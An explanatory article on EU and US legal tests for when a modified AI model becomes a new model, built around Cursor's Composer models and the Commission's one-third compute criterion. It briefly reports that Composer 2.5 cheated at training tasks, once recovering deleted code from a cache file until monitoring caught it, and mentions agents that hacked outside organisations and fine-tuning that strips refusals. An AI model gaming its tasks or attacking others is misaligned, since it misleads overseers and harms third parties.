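# Legal tests for when a modified AI model counts as a new model

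## Why does the law need to say when a modified AI model is new?

AI laws give companies that develop AI models duties such as documenting a model, testing it and reporting on its risks. Most of these duties apply to a particular model, but developers keep changing their models after release, and many build on models that other companies have released. A legal test for a "new model" determines which of these changes create new duties and who bears them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's and New York's laws on advanced models and several proposed laws each handle the question differently.

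Composer 2, a coding model launched on 19 March 2026 by Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a programming tool, illustrates the problem. The launch post advertised the model's coding ability but did not mention that Cursor had started from another company's model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A day later the Beijing developer Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor and named its own openly released model, Kimi K2.5, as the foundation, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". By Cursor's account, about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model had gone into Kimi K2.5 and the rest into Cursor's own training.

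A regulator has to decide whether Composer 2 is a new model or a modified version of Kimi, though Cursor could train and sell it without doing so.

### What developers change

A model of this kind consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion at a time. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs by some measure.

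Pre-training gives a model its general abilities. The developer feeds it a very large amount of text, and often images, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that material well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large pre-training run as the foundational one. Smaller experiments may come before it, and further training may come after.

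Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it changes some or all of the weights. It can be slight, as in low-rank adaptation, a popular technique that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It can also be very large. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages, first more training on data dominated by computer code and then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Cursor calls the first stage "continued pretraining", but it is fine-tuning in the broad sense because it starts from a model that Moonshot had already trained.

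Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and it need not share any of the teacher's weights because it learns only from the teacher's outputs. The teacher and student can also be the same model. Cursor did this for a later version, Composer 2.5. It inserted a written hint where the model had gone wrong, then trained the model to respond without the hint more as it did with it.

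Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into a single model, in the simplest case by averaging them. It takes very little computation, and the resulting model is derived from more than one earlier model.

Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for instance in 8 bits each instead of 16. The model then needs less memory, usually with a small loss of quality. Almost every stored number may change, even though the model has had no further training.

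Many other things that shape an AI product don't change the model's weights. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg arrange modifications on a ladder. The bottom rung is writing careful prompts for an unaltered model. Higher up are settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the outputs are, and retrieval, which supplies the model with documents to draw on. Fine-tuning is near the top, and distillation is the top rung. Tools belong with the lower rungs. Composer 2, for example, can edit files, run commands and search the web because the software around it lets it.

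*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture, meaning the layout of the network. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the model, while a new prompt changes only the system. This distinction can matter in court. Sun and colleagues cite the Chinese AlienChat case, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew the material out. The distinction helps identify which changes could produce a new model, but Sun and colleagues concede that it remains difficult to tell a new model from an updated version of an old one.

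Regulators often measure training by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as multiplying two numbers. For many language models, the Commission approximates compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another of the Commission's examples, training takes 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, which is roughly 10^23 FLOP and would take a single chip almost 23 years. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much. Ten thousand A100s would take about eleven weeks to perform that many operations.

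### Three jobs for one word

Lawmakers use the idea of a new model to decide who is responsible for it, when duties such as testing and reporting apply again, and when a time limit starts. These are separate questions, but a single definition often has to cover all three.

Responsibility under the AI Act falls mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the provider's duties, which include technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks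 later the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models, sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A company that has retrained someone else's model needs to know whether it counts as a provider and could receive such a request.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a company modifying an AI model can raise its risks by making it more capable or by weakening its safety features, sometimes without meaning to. For example, the original developer may have trained the model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and later training by someone else may undo the refusal. Holding the original developer responsible for all such changes would be simpler, but it fails because no developer can foresee them all.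 The modifier may also know too little about the underlying model to find the danger. However, the paper warns against directly regulating everyone who modifies a model. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and there are so many that rules for all of them would be hard to apply and could stifle useful work. The law therefore needs to distinguish modifications that shift responsibility from those that do not.

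Modifying a model can create new duties even when the same company remains responsible for it. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical and border-control systems, and a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new way of explaining its outputs. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians think it has become a different system and want a full, costly reassessment. They disagree with the provider about whether the old approval still covers what the hospital now uses. A similar problem arises with general-purpose models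 when a provider that has met all its duties for one model starts building the next version from it. The provider needs to know when the new version becomes a separate model with its own duties.

Compliance deadlines already depend on whether a modified model counts as new, too. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, while later models get no grace period. The Commission applies the grace period to a model's whole lifecycle. If a developer released a model in the EU in July 2025 and retrained it heavily in 2026, the Commission would regard the result as the same model, and the developer would still have until August 2027. If another company did the same retraining and became the provider of the result, its model would presumably count as new in 2026 and have to comply from the first day, even if its weights were identical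 to the developer's.

A per-generation limit would cap the gain in capability from one generation of models to the next and set a minimum interval between generations. Under such a limit, a company would have a strong reason to call an improved model an update rather than a new generation. No enacted law appears to contain one. The AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers of powerful models, but none of them restricts how far a model may surpass its predecessor or how soon it may follow.

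Cursor's models show how different the answers to the three questions can be. If a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor used about three times as much compute in its own training as went into Kimi. That is far above the one-third share that the Commission takes as a sign that a modifier has become the provider, so in the EU Cursor would probably be legally responsible for Composer 2.

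On 18 May 2026, two months after that launch, Cursor released Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, or saved set of weights, as the starting point, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the total compute at 85%. The model's behaviour changed even though the same company was in charge. Cursor trained the new version on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and found that, as the model became more capable, it also found cleverer ways to cheat at them. Once, when asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of the missing code from it, which Cursor's monitoring tools caught. Someone who held safety test results for Composer 2 would have good reason to ask for new ones, whether or not the law called 2.5 a new model.

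The effect of a waiting period would also vary, depending on what starts it. If the period ran from the large pre-training run, neither Composer model would start one, since both are built on Moonshot's run. If it ran from each release under a new name, Cursor would have started two in two months. If it ran from a change of provider, only Composer 2 would start one, not Composer 2.5. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with the AI developer SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, and that model would start a new period even under the pre-training rule.

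### Why the answer is a legal choice

Better measurement would not remove the disagreement over when a modified AI model is new. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, asked outside experts at what point a modified general-purpose model should count as a distinct one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) answered that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of that point. They reason that AI models are software, not fixed and easily separable objects like physical products, and that developers can alter them by increasing degrees, with effects that also vary by degree. They propose ways to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed, but leave the threshold to policymakers.

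The problem has been compared to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. The equivalent is a model whose parts have all changed but whose behaviour has not. Quantisation comes close to this, since it changes nearly all the stored numbers and users may notice nothing. Regulators have more reason to worry about the reverse case, where a short round of fine-tuning barely changes the weights but removes the model's refusals. A test that counted altered parts would miss this dangerous change while flagging harmless quantisation.

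Ferrario is more optimistic about finding a principled answer. On the theory Ferrario applies to the AI Act, an AI system remains the same system if it keeps its function, the commitments that define its proper working (accuracy, fairness, explainability and so on), and the degree to which it meets them. An earlier paper by Ferrario, *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), argues that this theory avoids the Ship of Theseus puzzle altogether, because the classical puzzle considers only a thing's physical components and neglects its purpose. In the hospital example, the new fairness constraints and explanations change the commitments, so the old system no longer exists unless its documentation provided for those changes in advance.

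Ferrario's criteria give an auditor something definite to check, but they depend on somebody having already written down what the system is for and what standards it must meet. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, which is one reason Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the Act's notion of substantial modification carries over to such models. Somebody must also decide how much a system's performance can change before it no longer counts as the same, though the criteria make these decisions easier to inspect.

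Parties to a dispute usually have a stake in where the line falls. In Ferrario's hospital case, the provider argues that the model is still the same one, which spares it a reassessment. In a companion example, a vendor offers airports two equally accurate versions of a face-recognition system and insists that the faster one is a different product so that it can charge more. Developers who know the line in advance could also plan around it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer who fine-tunes a model that falls just below a regulatory compute threshold instead of training a more capable one from scratch. If the law does not count the compute used to train the original model, the fine-tuned model may be as capable as a regulated one and still escape regulation.

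A recital of the AI Act states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission answered this question in its 2025 guidelines, but these do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

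## When does EU law make a modifier responsible for a new model?

Recital 97 of the AI Act mentions that a model may be modified into a new one, but it is part of the Act's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital cannot impose a duty by itself, and no article settles when a modified model counts as new. The Act defines a provider by who develops a model, which doesn't settle the question either. A company that spends an afternoon fine-tuning an open model and releases the result under a new name has arguably developed a model, but counting that as development would make many small firms providers. A rule that counted only training from scratch would exclude Cursor, even though most of the compute used for Composer 2 was its own.

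The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide the working test, which is whether the modifier has become the provider of the modified model. The paragraphs on modifiers are numbered 57 to 68 in the final version, C(2025) 7719, from November 2025, and 60 to 71 in the July text. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission appears to have avoided expressly calling the result of a modification a "new model". The EU rule therefore determines who is responsible for a modified model, and whether the model is new, if that matters at all, follows from that.

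### A significant change, and a third of the compute

Under paragraph 59, a downstream modifier becomes the provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes the model, other than the original provider or someone acting on its behalf. Generality is the range of tasks a model can handle. Systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers, such as those to public health or security, that are specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely. A significant change in any one of these is enough, so in principle someone who removes an advanced model's refusals without teaching it anything new could become its provider.

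Under paragraph 60, the European Commission takes it as a sign of significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's own training of Composer 2 used about nine times that much.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, paragraph 61 substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is its indicative threshold for calling a model general-purpose, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

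These substitutes are nearly always stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before reaching the threshold, while one who cannot find out reaches it at 3.3 × 10^24. The rule is cautious, but it has the awkward side effect that a developer that keeps its compute figures secret can bring other companies under the provider's duties sooner.

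It can be unclear who the modifier is when a developer lets customers fine-tune a model through an API, because the customer sends the training data but the developer keeps the weights. The European Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the developer would often count as modifying its own model, and the one-third criterion would not apply.

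### The Commission's reasons

The Commission chose not to treat everyone who fine-tunes a model as a provider, citing the Blue Guide, its 2022 handbook on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" that aim to alter its original performance, purpose or type. By analogy, someone who adjusts a model lightly has not made a new product. The analogy supports having a threshold but doesn't help in choosing one. It is also loose, because the Blue Guide passage concerns what the changes aim at, while the Commission's test in paragraph 59 concerns what they lead to. A company that accidentally weakens a model's safety training would fit the Commission's test better than the Blue Guide's wording.

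The European Commission set the compute threshold where it expects a modified model to have changed enough to justify giving the modifier a provider's duties (paragraph 62). The changes may matter to authorities and to companies building on the model, so they should be documented. The modification also probably used a lot of training data, which makes a copyright policy and a public summary of the data worthwhile. If the original model had systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter that risk.

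The Commission offers no measurements to support this expectation, and the point about data fits some modifications better than others. A company that uses its compute for reinforcement learning may train largely on the model's own attempts at tasks, with little outside text for a copyright policy to cover. The point about foresight is stronger, and it also implies that the original developer should anticipate what others will do to its model when their modifications fall below the threshold. That division of responsibility is reasonable as long as the original developer has a duty to assess systemic risk.

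Paragraph 63 explains why the line moves with the original model. As the Commission's approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D shows, training on a given set of documents takes more compute for a model with more parameters. If the line were fixed, someone modifying a large model would reach it with less data than someone modifying a small one. Taking the ratio removes the number of parameters:

(6 × P × D_modification) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_modification / D_original

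For ordinary training of all the weights, a modifier therefore meets the one-third criterion if it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. If two models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and each was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold for modifying either one is 5 trillion tokens. Under a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the limit would be about 69 billion tokens for the smaller model and 8 billion for the larger one.

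This argument justifies a threshold that rises with the number of parameters. The Commission's threshold also rises with the amount of original training data, and paragraph 63 contains no reason for that. If two models are the same size but one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion, a modifier can put ten times as much further training into the second before becoming its provider. A heavily trained model may take more effort to change, but that is an empirical claim that the Commission doesn't make.

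### What the modifier takes on

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties are fairly light. Recital 109 limits them to the modification, and in paragraph 65 the European Commission applies this limit to each duty. The technical documentation needs to describe only the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data used for it. The modifier therefore doesn't have to reconstruct how another company trained the original model, which it often couldn't do. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and no charge, is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

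The modifier does not seem to get the original developer's grace period. Clifford Chance read the duties as applying from 2 August 2025 to anyone who significantly changes a model already on the market.

Becoming a model's provider may also change which regulator supervises a company's AI systems. The AI Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices for AI systems whose provider also provides the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities cover most other systems. So if a company retrains an open model heavily enough to become its provider, supervision of the company's own chatbot built on that model would seem to pass from national authorities to the AI Office.

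A modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. Under paragraph 67, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware against theft and intrusion. Recital 109, which limits duties to the modification, appears to give little relief here, since paragraph 65 applies that limit only to documentation, copyright and the data summary. The practical reason is that whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon depends on everything the model has learned, and nobody can test that for the modification alone.

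The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually budget compute before a large training run, so the two weeks can start before training ends. The notification includes the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it.

A modifier can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply in the meantime. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the European Commission regards these as ways of managing a risk that still exists. A more promising argument is that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts that this level rises over time, so someone who retrains an ageing open model could try to show that even the improved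 version is well short of the current frontier.

### The fixed thresholds in the April 2025 draft

In April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* initially proposed fixed thresholds that applied regardless of how much compute the original model had used. A modifier would take on the ordinary duties after using more than a third of 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 3 × 10^21. At that stage, 10^22 FLOP was the proposed threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission later raised it to 10^23 after deciding that its examples of smaller models were non-commercial research projects and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

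The draft set separate conditions for systemic-risk duties. If the original model had systemic risk, the duties would apply once the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, roughly 3 × 10^24. If it did not, they would apply once the compute used for the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, provided that the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it.

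The draft set the threshold for modifiers at a third of a legal threshold that was the same for every model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, mistakenly describes the draft threshold as a third of the original model's compute and concludes that the same threshold applies in the final text. The table gives the modification compute, in FLOP, at which a modifier would reach each threshold.

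| Compute of the original | Draft: ordinary duties | Draft: systemic-risk duties | Final: original's compute known | Final: original's compute unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

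The final version is more lenient, at least for the ordinary duties, in every row where the modifier knows the original model's compute, and the difference grows with that compute. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for systemic-risk duties rose by a factor of 30. The threshold for ordinary duties rose by a factor of 30,000 because the final version uses the same threshold for both.

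The AI Office had proposed to presume that a modifier who exceeded the threshold was a provider, unless the modifier proved otherwise. In the final version, exceeding the threshold is an indication that the modifier is a provider, which the Commission weighs with other factors.

In April 2025, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk, and that few if any used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The final guidelines still describe the one-third threshold as mainly forward-looking. Cursor launched Composer 2, which is far above that threshold, about four months after the Commission issued the guidelines.

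### A modification of 31%

The final text leaves a gap because it has no counterpart to the draft's rule on combined compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below 10^25, so that company has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model. A second company then modifies the model using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the level at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. But the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original training, which is less than a third.

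Under the draft, the modifier would have had systemic-risk duties because the total training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Office explained that the original developer had no such duties and so would not have assessed the systemic risks. If the modifier had no such duties either, nobody would have assessed them.

The gap is fairly narrow. If the original took X FLOP, a modifier who uses at most a third of that compute can bring the total to at most 4X/3. This exceeds 10^25 only if X is more than 7.5 × 10^24, so the gap affects only originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Near the top of that range, however, a small modification is enough. For example, a model of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP passes 10^25 with a modification that adds about 1% more compute.

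It is unclear whether the final text covers these cases. Article 51(2) of the Act, which is binding, sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. If the original developer's compute counts towards the total, the presumption covers the modified model. But the duty to notify and the duties that follow from it fall on the provider. If the modifier is not the provider, it has none of these duties, and the original developer is responsible only for a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate a model does not solve this, because the duties that follow a designation also fall on a provider.

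The best argument for covering the 31% case is that the one-third criterion is only indicative. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) likewise says that compute is not the only thing that could show a sufficiently significant change. The guidelines also call the 10^23 line an "indicative criterion", and there the European Commission explains that a model below the line can exceptionally still be general-purpose and that one above it can fail to be. If the phrase has the same meaning in paragraph 60, a modifier who stays under a third could still be responsible for a new model. A modification that takes a model past 10^25 looks like a good candidate for such an exception, since the Act presumes a higher class of capability above that threshold.

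The European Commission's own advice to companies, however, favours the modifier. In its general FAQ, the Commission explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's compute. A company that read this would probably conclude that using 31% would not make it a provider. The drafting history also helps the modifier, because officials wrote a rule for exactly this situation and then left it out of the final guidelines, which don't explain why. Officials may have thought that Article 51(2) made the rule redundant, or they may have meant to spare such modifiers.

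The Commission could probably treat the modifier as the provider. The FAQ is a summary for a general audience, and it also calls for case-by-case assessment. But the Commission would have to make that decision about the particular model. Under the draft, the company could have worked out its legal position before training by adding two numbers.

The result is stranger if the modifier can neither know nor estimate how much compute the original model took. The fallback threshold would then be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A modification of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be 75 times that, so the modifier would count as a provider because it knew less about the original. Yet without the original's figure, it could not tell that the combined compute had passed 10^25 FLOP.

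Composer 2 does not fall into this gap, because Cursor's share of the training compute was so large. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the total, Composer 2 passes 10^25 FLOP provided that training Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Cursor would then be the provider of a model that the Act presumes to have high-impact capabilities, whether or not Kimi had them.

The same uncertainty applies to modifications that use very little compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that a compute threshold may be inadequate for modifications that substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without much further training. Paragraph 59 is broad enough to cover these modifications, since a significant change in systemic risk is sufficient. But the Commission has not given modifiers an indicator, comparable to the compute threshold, for recognising a significant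 change that took little compute. Its introductory page for companies, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, distinguishes only between "significant modifications" and "minor changes".

### Changes to the law and enforcement since 2025

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but apparently did not change when a modifier becomes responsible for a new model. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Its most notable effect is to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that it does not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the Act still applies to anyone who places such a model on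 the EU market, wherever they are. The Commission also does not appear to have revised the one-third criterion since November 2025, though it has committed to reviewing the guidelines as technology and the market develop.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act on its interpretation. It can demand access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedures on 20 July, including rules for evaluating models through APIs.

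Companies close to the compute threshold have reason to work out their position early. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, infers from the AI Office's first information requests that the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. A modifier that received such a request would need to estimate both its own training compute and the original developer's.

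So far the Commission seems to be focusing on companies that train their own models. Before enforcement began, Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to start with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both original providers, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. No public case appears to have depended on the one-third criterion, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on it.

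## When does a developer's own update count as a new model in the EU?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model retrained by its own developer is still the same model, however much compute the retraining uses. The one-third criterion applies only to changes by other companies. The model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, before or after the model goes on the market.

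The Commission needed a rule like this because, under the AI Act's recitals, providers of models with systemic risk should assess and reduce those risks, and keep the model secure, throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider can only do this if it knows which of its releases count as the same model.

If a developer spends 10^25 FLOP on pre-training a model and another 10^26 on reinforcement learning over the next two years, the result is still the same model, even though more than 90% of the training compute came after pre-training. If the developer instead pre-trains a small successor from scratch, the successor is a new model, even if it performs worse than the old one.

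The rule is harder to apply to models that don't descend from a single pre-training run. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a model over time, which suggests that the student model is part of its teacher's lifecycle. But a student trained from random weights on trillions of words of its teacher's output seems to have had its own large pre-training run. Merging models from separate pre-training runs causes a similar difficulty, because the result descends from more than one run.

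Cursor's models don't fit the rule well either, because Moonshot did the large pre-training run behind them. If Cursor is the provider of Composer 2, it is unclear when that model's lifecycle began. Like Composer 2, Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, so it is arguably a second modification of Moonshot's model. Cursor's share of the compute would then again be far above the one-third threshold, and Cursor would have two models to document. If Cursor had instead trained Composer 2.5 from Composer 2's weights, it would probably have had only one model to document.

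Since July 2026, when the European Union amended the Act, companies in the same undertaking have counted together in deciding whether the AI Office supervises an AI system built on their model. The lifecycle rule has no such wording. A sister company's retraining belongs to the same lifecycle only if it acts on the provider's behalf. A corporate group could presumably arrange or avoid this by contract.

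### Distinct models and model versions

The EU AI Office's April 2025 draft would have separated "distinct models" from "model versions". Another large pre-training run by the same developer would always have produced a distinct model. A developer's own modification would also have produced one if it used enough compute, and a smaller modification would have produced a version of the same model. The draft applied the same fixed thresholds as for downstream modifiers, roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Above the higher threshold, the AI Office would have presumed a significant change in systemic risk.

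The draft set the same thresholds for everyone, so who made a change mattered much less than it does now. But there were two thresholds, and an update could fall between them. If a developer used 10^23 FLOP to update its own model, the result would have been a distinct model for documentation but only a version of the existing model for risk assessment.

The lower threshold was so low that developers of large models would probably have crossed it with fairly routine updates. By the Commission's approximation for compute, a developer whose model uses 32 billion parameters at a time, as Kimi K2.5 does, would reach it after training on about 17 billion tokens. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's examples was trained on about 190 times as many tokens. The draft also didn't specify whether successive modifications should be counted together. If they were not, a developer could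 have avoided having a distinct model by dividing a large retraining into smaller ones.

For a distinct model, the provider would have drawn up separate documentation, training data summaries for the public and risk assessments. For a new version, it would have updated the existing documents, though the EU AI Office added that a version might still warrant a new risk assessment. A single copyright policy could cover all models and versions.

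### Why the Commission dropped the distinction

The AI Office had warned that this part of the draft was especially likely to change, and singled out its focus on the large pre-training run. The Commission kept that focus but dropped the thresholds for a developer's own modifications. By then it had consulted the public for a month, taken advice from a pool of experts and shown an earlier version to the member states.

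The European Commission based its final rule on a broad understanding of "model" because providers develop models through a continuous process, using techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging, which makes it difficult to distinguish one model from the next. The Commission does not appear to explain in the guidelines why the April thresholds dealt with this difficulty less well, though it did explain why it raised the draft's threshold for a general-purpose model.

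The stated reason also doesn't explain why the Commission did set a compute threshold for models that another company has fine-tuned or merged, which are just as hard to mark out. A better justification is that when another company modifies a model, someone has to decide whether that company takes on duties it didn't have before. The original developer already has the duties and only needs to keep performing them.

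### The August 2027 deadline

That justification doesn't work for models released in the EU before 2 August 2025, whose developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply under Article 111(3). The European Commission mentioned this deadline in its April draft but extended it to a model's whole lifecycle only in the final guidelines.

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in the EU in July 2025. In March 2026 it releases a retrained version under a new name, after using another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to retrain it. The table compares this case with smaller updates and with a model trained from scratch. The AI Office never explained how distinct models would affect the deadline, so the middle column is an inference from the draft's definitions.

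| Release in March 2026 | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update using 10^21 FLOP | Version: comply by August 2027 | Same model: comply by August 2027 |
| Update using 10^23 FLOP | Distinct for ordinary duties, which apply at once; systemic-risk duties by August 2027 | Same model: comply by August 2027 |
| Update using 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Distinct for all duties, which apply at once | Same model: comply by August 2027 |
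| New model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP | Distinct: ordinary duties apply at once | New model: ordinary duties apply at once |

The heavily retrained model has about 17 months longer to comply than under the draft. The result in the last row is odder, because a new model that took a twentieth of the compute used for that retraining needs its documentation on the day of release, while the retrained model can wait until August 2027.

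The date of first release matters as much as the amount of training. If two developers pre-trained similar models in spring 2025 and one released its model in July and the other in September, only the first has until 2027 to comply, and that deadline also covers every later update to its model. The second had to comply on release. If the second developer's model was going to pass 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission also expected the developer to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025, before the model was on the market.

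Even after August 2027, providers of older models do not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn material, where past actions cannot be undone or where information about the training data is missing or disproportionately burdensome to retrieve. They must disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the data summary. A developer would find it hard to justify such an exception for data it first used in 2026, when it already knew what it would have to disclose.

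The 2026 amendments did not change the dates. The amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026, rewrote Article 111(2) and added a fourth paragraph but left Article 111(3) unchanged. The deadline is easy to miss. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists only regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, under 2 August 2027. The chart in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, also omits the deadline.

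Under the rewritten Article 111(2), high-risk AI systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type, come under those rules only if their designs later change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Retraining an older model does not end its protection the way a significant redesign does for an older system.

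This contrast supports the Commission's reading, since the legislators wrote a redesign condition into one paragraph and left it out of the next. The difference also has a practical reason, since most older high-risk systems have no compliance deadline. Without the condition, a company could keep redesigning an exempt system forever. Older models must comply by August 2027 whether or not they are redesigned. The new fourth paragraph, which gave generative AI systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the rule on marking synthetic content, has no redesign condition either. However, recital 97 refers to models being modified into new ones, and the Court of Justice could decide that a sufficiently retrained model first reached the market in 2026.

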